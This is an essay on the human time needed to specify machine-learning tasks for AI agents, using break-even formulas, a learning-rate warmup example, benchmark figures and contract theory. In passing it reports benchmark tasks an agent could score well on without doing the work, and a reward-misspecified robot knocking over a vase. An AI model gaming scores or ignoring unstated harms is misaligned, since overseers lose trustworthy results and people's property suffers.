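# The cost of specifying machine learning work for AI systems

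## When handing over a task saves time

Researchers who build machine learning models increasingly hand parts of the work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor and a compute cluster. Before the agent starts, the requester has to write a specification that gives the goal, the limits, the relevant context and the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions a result must meet to count as done. For some tasks, writing the specification takes the requester about as long as doing the task.

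Practitioners disagree about how often handing over a task saves time. Some hold that writing precise instructions is most of the work, others that capable models need only a sentence or two, and others that requirements become clear only once someone is doing the work. Much of the disagreement is about the size of a few quantities in a simple calculation.

### A one-sentence request

A researcher might ask an AI system to "check whether learning-rate warmup matters for our 1B-parameter model." The model has a billion parameters, which are numbers that training changes a little at every step, and the learning rate sets how large each change is. With warmup, the learning rate starts low and rises to its peak over the first part of training, instead of starting there.

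A colleague at the next desk could probably act on that sentence. Anyone else would have to settle at least the following:

- the baseline configuration: the code, data, batch size and optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters)
- the warmup lengths to compare, since "matters" could mean some warmup against none, or a long one against a short one
- what the learning rate does after the warmup, whether it stays at the peak or decays
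- the token budget, or how much text each run trains on
- the number of seeds (a seed fixes the random elements of a run, and repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of a difference is luck)
- the metric, which could be the final loss, a score on some later test or the number of runs that become unstable
- the smallest effect of interest
- how to score a run that fails outright
- the compute limit, and whether a smaller, cheaper model may stand in for the real one
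- whether to retune the peak learning rate in each arm of the comparison or to hold it fixed

A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that affects whether the result is acceptable. The ten choices may not all matter in this way. For example, a requester may not care whether the agent runs three seeds or four. But the agent still has to make every choice the request leaves open, and the option it picks is its default.

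The default choice about whether to retune can reverse the finding. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained a language model of 100 million parameters for a million updates at three peak learning rates. One set of runs warmed up for 1,000 updates and another for the first tenth of training. The figures are validation losses, which measure the model's error on text held back from training, so lower is better.

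| Peak learning rate | Short warmup | Long warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 |
| Best of the three | 3.311 | 3.314 |

Competent agents can reach different conclusions about whether a long warmup helps, depending on how they set the peak learning rate. If the team's existing recipe uses 0.002, an agent that holds the rate fixed will report that a long warmup helps a good deal. If the recipe used 0.0005, the same procedure would show that a long warmup does harm. An agent that picks the best rate for each arm will find a gap of 0.003, which few people would act on without more seeds.

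The best warmup length depends on the peak learning rate. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), by far the main benefit of warmup is that it lets a network tolerate larger learning rates. The experiments in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) are consistent with this. Over most of the range tested, a larger peak rate needed a proportionally longer warmup to reach its best loss. Comparing warmup lengths at one fixed peak rate therefore largely measures how well each length suits that rate.

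The reversal does not show that warmup has no benefit. It comes from a model a tenth the size of the one in the request, and it compares a short warmup with a long one, with no run that omits warmup. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, did test training without warmup, on a model of 124 million parameters with the common optimizer AdamW. They swept the learning rate and still found a lasting gap in favour of warmup. Changing the optimizer could shrink or remove the gap, so the baseline configuration is another open choice that can decide the answer. The token budget is a third, because Topollai and Choromanska show pairs of runs in which the longer warmup is behind early in training and ahead later, well after both warmups have ended.

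An agent also can't simply look up what experts do about retuning. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tuned the learning rate on the standard versions of its 1.3B-parameter models and reused it unchanged for its new method, on the grounds that final performance under its schedule is not very sensitive to the rate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives reasons to worry about reusing settings this way. It found that tuning the learning rate alone made training with the widely used GPT-3 recipe up to twice as fast, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a rival method look much better than it is. It also suggests that small models can be poor stand-ins for larger ones, since optimizers that gave speedups of 1.3 to 1.4 times below a billion parameters gave only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

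### What to count

Specification cost, S, is the human time spent working out and writing the specification. Working it out can take longer than typing it. "Retune the peak learning rate in each arm, over three values" takes ten seconds to type, but the requester has to know that the specification needs it.

Checking time, V, is the time a person spends deciding whether the agent's result is acceptable. For the warmup request, that person reads the training curves, confirms that both arms saw the same data, and judges whether the gap is bigger than the noise. Clear acceptance criteria can reduce V, so minutes added to S are sometimes recovered later, though rarely in full, because someone still has to check the result.

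The sum below leaves out the time a requester spends waiting for the system to finish, because they can do something else meanwhile. Waiting time still matters to someone with a deadline, and it varies between models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, compared with about 75 for its predecessor.

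Compute cost is also left out, because it is measured in money or machine hours and can change very differently from S. The warmup check needs two training runs if each arm is run once, but eighteen if each arm is run at three peak rates with three seeds per rate. That multiplies the compute bill by nine but adds only one clause to the request.

### The break-even point

The calculation also uses task time, T, which is the time the requester would need to do the task without delegating it. The last quantity is success probability, p, the chance that the agent's result is acceptable.

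Suppose the requester tries the agent once and, if the result is no good, does the task in person. S and V fall due in every case, since even a good result needs checking before anyone knows that it is good. With probability 1 − p the result fails, and the requester then spends T on top. The expected human time is

S + V + (1 − p)T.

Without the agent the task takes T. Delegation therefore saves time only if S + V + (1 − p)T is less than T, which rearranges to

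S + V < pT.

The break-even point is the specification time at which handing over the task neither saves nor loses time, S = pT − V. If V exceeds pT, the break-even point is below zero, and handing over the task loses time however short the request is.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, uses almost the same expression but adds the model's running time and leaves out S. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so a model has to succeed more than 27% of the time before delegation saves time, even if the request takes no time to write. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time and would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time and would have saved them about 45 minutes per task, so a specification that took 45 minutes to write would have cancelled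 the saving.

The formula treats p as fixed, but a requester can usually raise it by writing more. An extra minute of specification saves time overall if it raises p by more than 1/T, with T in minutes. On a seven-hour task, another hour of writing has to raise p by about 14 percentage points to break even. Patwardhan and colleagues found some evidence that a more detailed specification helps. When they cut their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse.

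After a failure, the requester can also have the agent try again. S is already spent, so a second attempt is worth making whenever V is less than pT. However, p may be much lower for the second attempt. If the first report on warmup failed because the agent held the learning rate fixed, a rerun of the same request is likely to fail for the same reason. Adding the missing sentence to the request helps, but requires a clarification round.

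### A ten-minute task

A researcher wants to give a plot a logarithmic axis, a different colour for the baseline, and error bars computed over seeds. Doing it by hand takes ten minutes. Describing the change, including which file and which runs to use, takes six. Checking the new plot against the data takes three, and the agent gets it right nine times in ten. With T = 10, S = 6, V = 3 and p = 0.9, the expected time for handing over the task is 6 + 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 minutes, the same as doing it by hand.

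This calculation probably overstates the time a failure takes, because somebody who has spent six minutes deciding what the plot should show has already done part of the job and would not need the full ten minutes afterwards. But even if all six minutes count towards the manual version, the expected time falls only to 9.4 minutes, which is 36 seconds less than making the plot by hand from the start.

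A better model does not help much either, since even with p = 1 the researcher saves only one minute. It is hard to save time by delegating short tasks because describing the task and checking the result take a few minutes however small the task is, and that is most of the time the researcher would have spent doing it.

### A seven-hour task

In *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing, January 2026), Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worked through a much longer case. He used three variables: the time the task would take a person, the probability of success, and an "AI Process Time" that combines requesting, waiting and evaluating. In his example, which uses rounded numbers from GDPval, the task takes an expert seven hours, checking the model's attempt takes one hour, and the model succeeds 72% of the time.

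With T = 7, V = 1 and p = 0.72, pT is 5.04 hours. Subtracting the hour of checking leaves 4.04 hours, before counting the time to write the prompt. Mollick puts the average saving at 3 hours. He notes that writing prompts takes time but doesn't say how much. The difference between the two figures implies about an hour per task.

The measured averages of 404 and 109 minutes, used in place of the rounded ones, also give a saving of almost exactly 3 hours (182 minutes), but with no time spent on prompting. The 3 could also be a mistake, with time spent reported in place of time saved, because the rounded figures give an expected time spent of 2.96 hours, again without prompting. The implied hour is therefore weak evidence of how long people take to write such prompts.

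The 72% should also be compared with other reported rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that the model's Thinking version beat or tied the human expert in 70.9% of comparisons and its Pro version in 74.1%. If only clear wins count, the rates drop to 49.8% and 60.0%. A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for the newer model. The table gives the break-even point at each rate, in hours of specification per task.

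| Model and standard of success | p | Break-even S, rounded times (7 h and 1 h) | Break-even S, measured times (404 and 109 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, win rate | 0.390 | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, clear wins | 0.498 | 2.49 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, clear wins | 0.600 | 3.20 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, wins or ties | 0.709 | 3.96 | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, wins or ties | 0.741 | 4.19 | 3.17 |
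| GPT-5.5, wins or ties | 0.849 | 4.94 | 3.90 |

Newer models are harder to place in the table. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on a variant of the benchmark as Elo scores, which rank models relative to one another and do not give a value for p.

Work that loses to an expert's can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate the GPT-5 deliverables that lost. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or worse. If only those count as failures, GPT-5's p rises from 0.39 to roughly 0.82, and the break-even point on the measured times rises from under an hour to more than three and a half. Changing the requester's standard can therefore change the answer as much as a new generation of model does. However, about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and a calculation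 in hours doesn't include the harm from letting one through.

The larger difficulty in applying these success rates elsewhere is that the specification work, S, had already been done. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the GDPval requests, included the full context of each task, and revised them as reviewers went over each task an average of five times. The success rates apply to specifications of that quality, and the study does not count the hours spent producing them.

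The one-sentence warmup request falls far short of that standard. Suppose that acceptability depended on all ten open choices, and that the agent's default independently had a 90% chance of matching the requester's wish on each. Then p could be at most 0.9^10, or about 0.35, however well the agent ran the experiment.

### Reuse, and work nobody would have done

So far each specification has covered one task. If it covers n tasks, specification takes S/n per task, and handing over the work saves time when S/n + V < pT. If the six minutes of instructions for the plot cover five plots of the same kind, specifying each one takes 1.2 minutes, and the researcher saves 4.8 minutes a plot instead of nothing. V stays the same for each plot, so however often the instructions are reused, the saving per plot cannot exceed pT − V, which is six minutes.

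Much of a good warmup specification would be reusable. The rules on seeds, token budget, metric and retuning would work just as well for a later question about batch size, and so would the project background that a newly started agent lacks (the "cold-start problem").

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote one general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images, inspect them and fix what looked wrong. The prompt raised the win rate by five percentage points. Five percent of 404 minutes is about 20 minutes per task, so even if the prompt had taken ten hours to perfect, it would have saved that much time after about thirty tasks. In a less formal example from OpenAI, an employee automated a weekly business report and saved 5 to 10 hours a week. If the set-up took 20 hours, the automation would save that much time within two to four weeks.

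The sum also changes when the alternative to handing over a task is to leave it undone, because then there is no T to save. Mollick had an agent build a complete 1980s-style adventure game, art included, from one short prompt. The specification took little work because almost any game would do. Programming such a game takes weeks, but nothing suggests that Mollick would otherwise have spent them, so it would be odd to say that the agent saved him that time.

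Let B be the number of hours the requester would have been willing to spend to get the result. If B is less than T, the requester would not do the task without an agent, and would drop it after an agent's failed attempt. The benefit of a successful attempt is therefore B rather than the time saved, and delegation is worthwhile when S + V is less than pB. Suppose the warmup check would take a researcher two working days, but the answer is worth four hours to the team. With p = 0.7, delegation is worthwhile if writing the request and checking the report take less than 2.8 hours in total.

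## The view that precise instructions are most of the work

Better models raise p, but some practitioners doubt that they can reduce S much. They think S has a minimum, which is the least time a requester needs to work out and write down enough for the agent to produce an acceptable result. If that minimum is close to T, delegation will not save time however good the agent becomes. The main arguments for this view are much older than AI agents.

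### Dijkstra and Brooks

In the 1970s some people hoped to replace programming languages with ordinary English or Dutch, reasoning that people would have less to do if the machine did more. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra disagreed in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short note from late in the decade. Dijkstra argued that communicating across an interface is also work, so changing the interface can give both sides more to do rather than just dividing a fixed amount of labour differently.

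Dijkstra also thought that formal languages save effort, because their few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that ordinary prose allows. A training script will usually stop with an error if it has no peak learning rate, but the instruction "check whether warmup matters" reads well without one.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. They did take decades to build, but millions of people now use them without much trouble. His point about communication still holds, since a person who does a task alone never has to explain it to anyone. But his note gives no estimate of how much work the explaining adds, and on a long task it could be a small share of the total.

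In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the work of building software into essence and accident. The essence is working out a precise structure of data, algorithms and functions, and the accident is expressing that structure in a programming language and getting it to run on a real machine. Brooks wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." If a fraction e of the work is essential, a tool that eliminates the rest makes the whole job only 1/e times faster. A tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the work is accidental, and Brooks doubted that it was.

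Suppose that the essential work all stays with the requester, so that S is at least eT. Delegation then saves time only if

e < p − V/T.

For Mollick's seven-hour task, e has to be below about 0.58, and for the ten-minute plot, below 0.6. These limits are almost the same, but the results differ because describing the plot takes six of the ten minutes, while few seven-hour tasks take four hours to describe.

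This view is weakest in assuming that all the essential work stays with the requester. Brooks counted design and testing as essential, and agents now do much of both. But an agent cannot supply the knowledge of what the requester wants and why. Economic research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fits this narrower version of the view. It found that people who understood the problem they were working on succeeded more often with a coding agent, while training in coding made no such difference. However, the gap between experts and people with moderate knowledge of the subject was modest, and success rates don't measure how long people took to decide what they wanted.

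### Whether a detailed specification is code

In Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez goes further than Brooks and argues that a specification is no easier to write than the program. OpenAI had published a specification for Symphony, its program for managing coding agents, and invited readers to have an agent build their own version in any language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code. It listed database fields, gave the exact formula for the delay before a retry, and in places set out the algorithm in pseudocode. It was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation.

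It also didn't work reliably. Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The resulting program had several bugs, and even after Gonzalez prompted Claude to fix them, the program made no progress on a test job that asked only for a blank code repository. More detail might not have helped. The specification of YAML, a common format for configuration files, is extremely detailed and comes with a suite of tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully follow it.

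This was one attempt, with one agent, in a fairly uncommon language. The document's length is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a line of specification takes as long to write as a line of code, a document a sixth as long as the code takes a sixth of the time. For S to equal T, each line of specification would have to take six times as long as a line of code. That is conceivable if each line records a hard decision, but the programmer would have had to make most of those decisions anyway.

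Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal specification, rejects the slogan itself in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. A specification describes a set of acceptable programs, and code is one member of that set. Adding detail makes the set smaller. The specification is sufficient once the requester would be happy with any reasonable program left in the set, even if thousands remain. Wayne's example is a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres, which leaves open the programming language, the layout and whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. The request is sufficient if the requester would accept any tool that does the conversion, but a requester who wants a text box on a website has to say so.

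Whether a specification is sufficient therefore depends on how particular the requester is, and Symphony is a demanding case because other software has to work with it. Wayne also notes elsewhere that a high-level formal specification can be orders of magnitude smaller than the code, and that getting one from 95% to 99% correct takes much more work than getting it from 85% to 95%. On average, each of the last four percentage points takes more than two and a half times as much work as each of the previous ten, so someone trying to save time should usually stop well before the specification is complete.

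### Why contracts leave things out

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would set out what each party must do in every situation that could arise, but no real contract does. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that buys its coal from the mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and purity is hard to define in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver coal full of it. For Hart, the critical question about any such contract is who decides what it leaves out. When a person delegates work to an agent, the agent decides what the instructions leave out, at least until somebody checks the result.

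People leave these gaps partly because closing them takes effort. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, distinguishes the "ink costs" of writing a clause from the "search costs" of thinking through what could go wrong. Anyone can foresee that the price of oil might rise, but two firms may still sign a contract without thinking of it. Similarly, a researcher who knows that the best learning rate can change with the warmup length may not think of it when typing the request.

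Tirole's model is mostly about bargaining between a buyer and a seller, but without the bargaining it gives a simple rule for how long to think before sending a request. Let q be the chance that the obvious specification is wrong, b the chance that thinking beforehand reveals the mistake, and a the human time needed to fix it afterwards. Thinking then saves qba on average. If q is 0.3 and a is 60 minutes, even a requester certain to find the mistake saves only 18 minutes on average, so looking for longer than that isn't worthwhile. A requester who follows this rule will knowingly send incomplete requests.

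Very small drafting costs can make vague terms such as "best efforts" the best choice, even in a contract worth billions. In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, Rinehart (2025) explains this result by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry. Suppose a contract recognises ten grades of performance and the parties consider adding an eleventh. They would have to write rules that separate the new grade from its neighbours, and the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of grades. The benefit is tiny, because the new grade matters only in a narrow band of cases.

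In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), Battigalli and Maggi show that the cost of describing terms leaves two kinds of gap in a contract. Under discretion, the contract doesn't describe the required behaviour in enough detail, as when a request asks for "a sensible number of seeds". Under rigidity, the terms don't vary enough with circumstances. An order to train every run on 20 billion tokens is precise, but it wastes compute on a run that fails in the first hour.

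Language models can do some of the drafting. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study at BMW in which a tool turned short work tickets into formal test scenarios in under five minutes. Practitioners said this often saved a full developer-day per feature. People then check that the draft matches what they intended, rather than writing it themselves. Checking still counts towards S, but it is quicker than writing, so the floor is lower than Gonzalez's argument implies.

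In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply contract theory to the reward function, the score that an AI system trained by trial and error learns to maximise. Designers write incomplete reward functions for much the same reasons that lawyers write incomplete contracts. They fail to think of a case, decide that covering it isn't worth the effort, or have no workable way to express it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

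Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function includes nothing about vases. A human mover with an equally short contract would walk round the vase, because law and custom add implied terms that the mover can work out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI systems will need some similar outside source of norms.

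The example is as much evidence against a high floor as for it. The mover's contract can be one sentence long because both parties share a lot of knowledge that nobody has to write down. Unlike the robot, an agent built on a language model has been trained on a vast amount of text about how people do things, including how they run experiments, so it can usually fill a gap with what most researchers would do. Public text is much less help with the habits of one particular team.

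### What Anthropic's staff reported in 2025

An Anthropic engineer knew a great deal about how the team's code worked that Claude lacked by default. Writing the perfect prompt would have meant putting all of that knowledge into words, so the engineer preferred to do the task alone. The engineer called this the "cold start problem" and thought it was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude. Another employee probably wouldn't bother using Claude for anything likely to take under ten minutes.

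Both remarks come from an August 2025 study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Several generations have replaced them since, so the figures are historical.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Their explanations were mostly about working back and forth with Claude and validating its output, especially where mistakes would be serious. Those activities fall under V and interventions (any human input after the agent has started) more than S, so the result is weaker support for a high floor than it seems. Some respondents may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean handing over work with no checking. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more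 productive. The answers are self-reports from people who were not anonymous and whose employer makes Claude.

Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the estimated difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. If the nature of the work fixed the minimum human input, harder tasks should have needed more of it. But the messages may have become longer, and the analysis doesn't report how long people took to write them.

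By the summer of 2026 staff were delegating much more. In Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu of Anthropic reported that 65% of the product engineering team's code changes came from Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the company's chat channels. Claude Tag remembers the preferences a team states in a channel, which addresses part of the cold-start problem because nobody has to repeat them in every request.

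Developers in general still face this problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey published in November, 59% of developers said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. These figures count developers who give each reason, so they don't show what share of tasks take more effort to delegate than to do.

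### Which choices need stating

A specification needs to settle an open choice only if the choice matters to the requester and the agent's default would be wrong. For the warmup request, an agent with access to the team's code can find the baseline configuration and the usual token budget, and the exact number of seeds may not matter. Three of the ten choices probably need a sentence each: whether to retune the peak learning rate, whether "matters" means warmup versus no warmup, and the smallest effect worth knowing about.

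Suppose the agent's default has a 99% chance of being right on each of the other seven choices and a 50% chance on each of these three. If the requester specifies nothing, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99^7 × 0.5^3, or about 12%. Three sentences on the doubtful choices raise it to 93%, while seven on the safe choices raise it only to 12.5%.

Defenders of a high floor can reply that the requester has to know which three sentences to write. Picking three of the ten choices at random would raise the chance of success only to about 25% on average. To pick well, the requester has to know the subject well enough to see that retuning could reverse the finding, and know the agent well enough to predict what it will do when the request doesn't mention retuning. Experience with one model may not help much in predicting how the next will behave.

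The reply is right that this takes time, but much of that time would be spent even without delegation. A researcher who ran the warmup check by hand would also have to decide whether to retune, so that thinking is already part of T. If the check takes two working days and the decision takes an hour, delegation can still save most of the two days. The extra work is in predicting the agent's defaults and explaining things the researcher would otherwise have used without putting them into words, such as which of four similar scripts is the current one. Dijkstra had this work of communication in mind, and it makes up most of the cold-start problem.

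### Where the floor is high

The floor is high relative to T when explaining the task takes nearly as long as doing it, or when deciding what to do is most of the work. Small edits in familiar code are the clearest example of slow explanation, because the researcher already knows which line to change and could often change it in the time it takes to describe. The same edit in unfamiliar code is better suited to delegation, because T includes the time it takes to find the right line. Anthropic's staff tended to hand over simple tasks in areas they didn't know well.

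Gonzalez's argument is strongest for new methods with no precedent. Even a minimal specification of one takes a lot of effort, because most of the work is deciding what the method is. Suppose a researcher has an idea for a new optimizer. There is no reference implementation to copy and no published score to match. The agent's default settings will come from existing optimizers, which may be exactly what the new one is meant to improve on. The researcher has to work out the details, and by the time the description is precise enough to hand over, it may well be close to code.

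A prompt can be much shorter when the agent has an existing example to follow. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a survey of 99 developers, one respondent's sample prompt asked for a new feature "doing x and y", based on a named file and an existing example in another. The prompt is a single sentence because the two files contain nearly everything else the agent needs.

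Brooks identified a similar exception in 1986. In a few areas, such as sorting, programs could already generate other programs from a statement of the problem. Problems in those areas have few parameters, many known methods of solution, and explicit rules for choosing between them. Much routine machine learning work comes close to this description.

| Task | Floor relative to T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
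| Ten-minute edit in familiar code | High | Describing the edit takes most of the time needed to make it |
| New training method with no precedent | High | Deciding what the method is takes up most of the work |
| Small edit in unfamiliar code | Lower | The requester would first have to learn the code |
| Sweep over batch sizes with an existing script | Low | A few parameters describe the whole task |
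| Translation of a well-tested library into another language | Low | The old code and its tests already describe the result |
| Throwaway dashboard for training runs | Low | Almost any reasonable version will do |

The warmup check is closer to the batch-size sweep than to the new method. Its floor is probably higher than the sweep's, because the requester has to notice the question about retuning, but the experiment is standard and takes far longer to run and analyse than to describe.

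## The view that capable models need only short instructions

People who think short instructions are enough expect more and more delegated work to resemble the batch-size sweep, where a few sentences start many hours of work. They argue that agents can take on longer tasks while requests take about as long to write as before, and that agents can find or supply most of the detail that requesters used to write down.

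### The falling ratio

Suppose a request takes half an hour to write (S). If the requester would need one hour to do the task (T), S is 50% of T. If they would need 27 hours, S is less than 2% of T.

The best-known evidence that agents can handle longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and treats the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and the agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

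*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. At that doubling rate, T grows tenfold in a year, so S/T would fall by 80% even if S doubled.

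The break-even point rises just as fast. At the time horizon, p is 0.5 by definition. If checking takes 27% of task time, as it did in GDPval, the break-even point is 23% of that time, which is 14 minutes for a one-hour task and 6.2 hours for a 27-hour task. A request that takes half an hour to write therefore loses 16 minutes on the one-hour task but saves 5.7 hours on the 27-hour task.

The argument depends more on the doubling time than on the exact horizon, and the doubling time is the more reliable figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

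People seem to be giving AI systems longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's agent, had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated those hours from transcripts, so they are rough. The figure is also weak evidence about the typical request, because a user needed only one long request to be counted.

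### What the time horizons leave out

METR's tasks come already written. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. S is therefore complete before the agent starts, and the time horizon doesn't include it.

Writing such tasks is hard even for specialists. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, nearly a third in total. The usual reasons were that the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily score well without doing the work. Everyday requests should need less repair, since a person can judge a result from a looser description than an automatic scorer can.

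The task times are also too long for the break-even formula because the professionals had little background on each task. METR compares these professionals to new hires or freelance contractors. A requester who knows the project might need far less than 27 hours for the same work.

Agents also appear to do worse on work that nobody has prepared for them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate. An estimate based on METR's data put the frontier at 26.7 hours at the start of September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee. Neither comparison shows how much of the shortfall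 comes from missing instructions, because real work differs from METR's tasks in other ways too.

The falling ratio also assumes that S stays roughly constant, but longer tasks usually involve more choices. Let a be the time it takes to state the goal and the main limits. Let c be the extra specification time for each hour of work, to cover the choices that the agent would otherwise get wrong. Then S = a + cT, and

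S/T = a/T + c.

As T grows, the ratio falls towards c rather than zero. If p is 0.5 and checking takes 27% of T, handing over even a very long task saves time only if c is below 0.23, or about 14 minutes of specification per hour of work. The case for short instructions therefore depends on how far agents can reduce c by filling in missing detail themselves.

### Reading code, logs and past experiments

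Agents are already good at finding relevant code. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks from real software projects and recorded when they first opened a file that the developers' solution had changed. The agents opened such a file in 97% of cases, and a written overview of the project did not help them do so meaningfully sooner.

For the warmup request, the agent can find the baseline configuration and the token budget in the team's records. It can also look at past runs that differ only in their seed to help decide how many seeds to run, and it might find that a colleague made the same comparison last year.

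In Willison's interview, Cat Wu of Anthropic also recommended keeping most of a company's chat channels public, because Claude Tag searches them for context and can use only what it has access to. Public channels ease the cold-start problem for anything that someone has put in writing.

Records show what a team did, which is not always what it would do now. If the team held the peak learning rate fixed in its last six experiments because it was short of compute, an agent that copies those experiments will keep the rate fixed even after the shortage has ended.

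### Existing code and tests as the specification

Sometimes the requester wants a new version of something that already exists. In the same interview, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar said a codebase is a specification, and perhaps the only copy of it, since nobody knows every branch of a large program. Shihipar's example was Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Claude Code relies on. Its creator spent about a year writing the original by hand in the language Zig. Anthropic has since rewritten it in Rust, and Claude Code now runs on the new version.

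A full written description of Bun's behaviour would be enormous, but the rewrite needs very little description because anyone unsure what the new program should do can run the old one and see. The same is true when a researcher wants a training script moved to a different software library. The port could take days, but the researcher could write the acceptance criterion in a minute by requiring both versions to produce the same loss curve, within a small tolerance, from the same starting parameters and data order.

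Shihipar's condition for a rewrite is a good test suite, which many projects don't have. Gloaguen and colleagues had to use an agent to write new tests for the lesser-known projects in their study. The new and existing tests together ran 75% of the changed code on average, and as little as 2.5% in the worst case. An agent can pass every test and still get the untested code wrong, so the requester has to check that code, which raises V, or ask for more tests, which raises S.

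An exact copy also keeps the old program's mistakes. If the original script computes the validation loss incorrectly, a port that matches its loss curve will do the same. The requester has to say which behaviour should change, but may not know about the mistake.

### Standing instructions and saved skills

Details that apply to many tasks need to be written only once. Many teams keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, alongside their code, and agents read it at the start of every session. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, which an agent can open when needed. Instruction files and skills save time only if they raise p or replace something the requester would otherwise have to write.

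Gloaguen and colleagues tested instruction files on 438 programming tasks. Of these, 300 came from popular Python projects that had no such file, and 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Four agents attempted every task both without a file and with an AI-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. A task counted as solved if all its tests passed.

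The generated files slightly lowered the success rate and the developers' files slightly raised it. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. But *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes another study, of Codex agents, that found improvements in efficiency.

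The agents did follow the instruction files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. The most likely reason for the small effect is that the project already contained much of the same information. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting an instruction file to what an agent needs but can't find in the project, such as an unusual convention.

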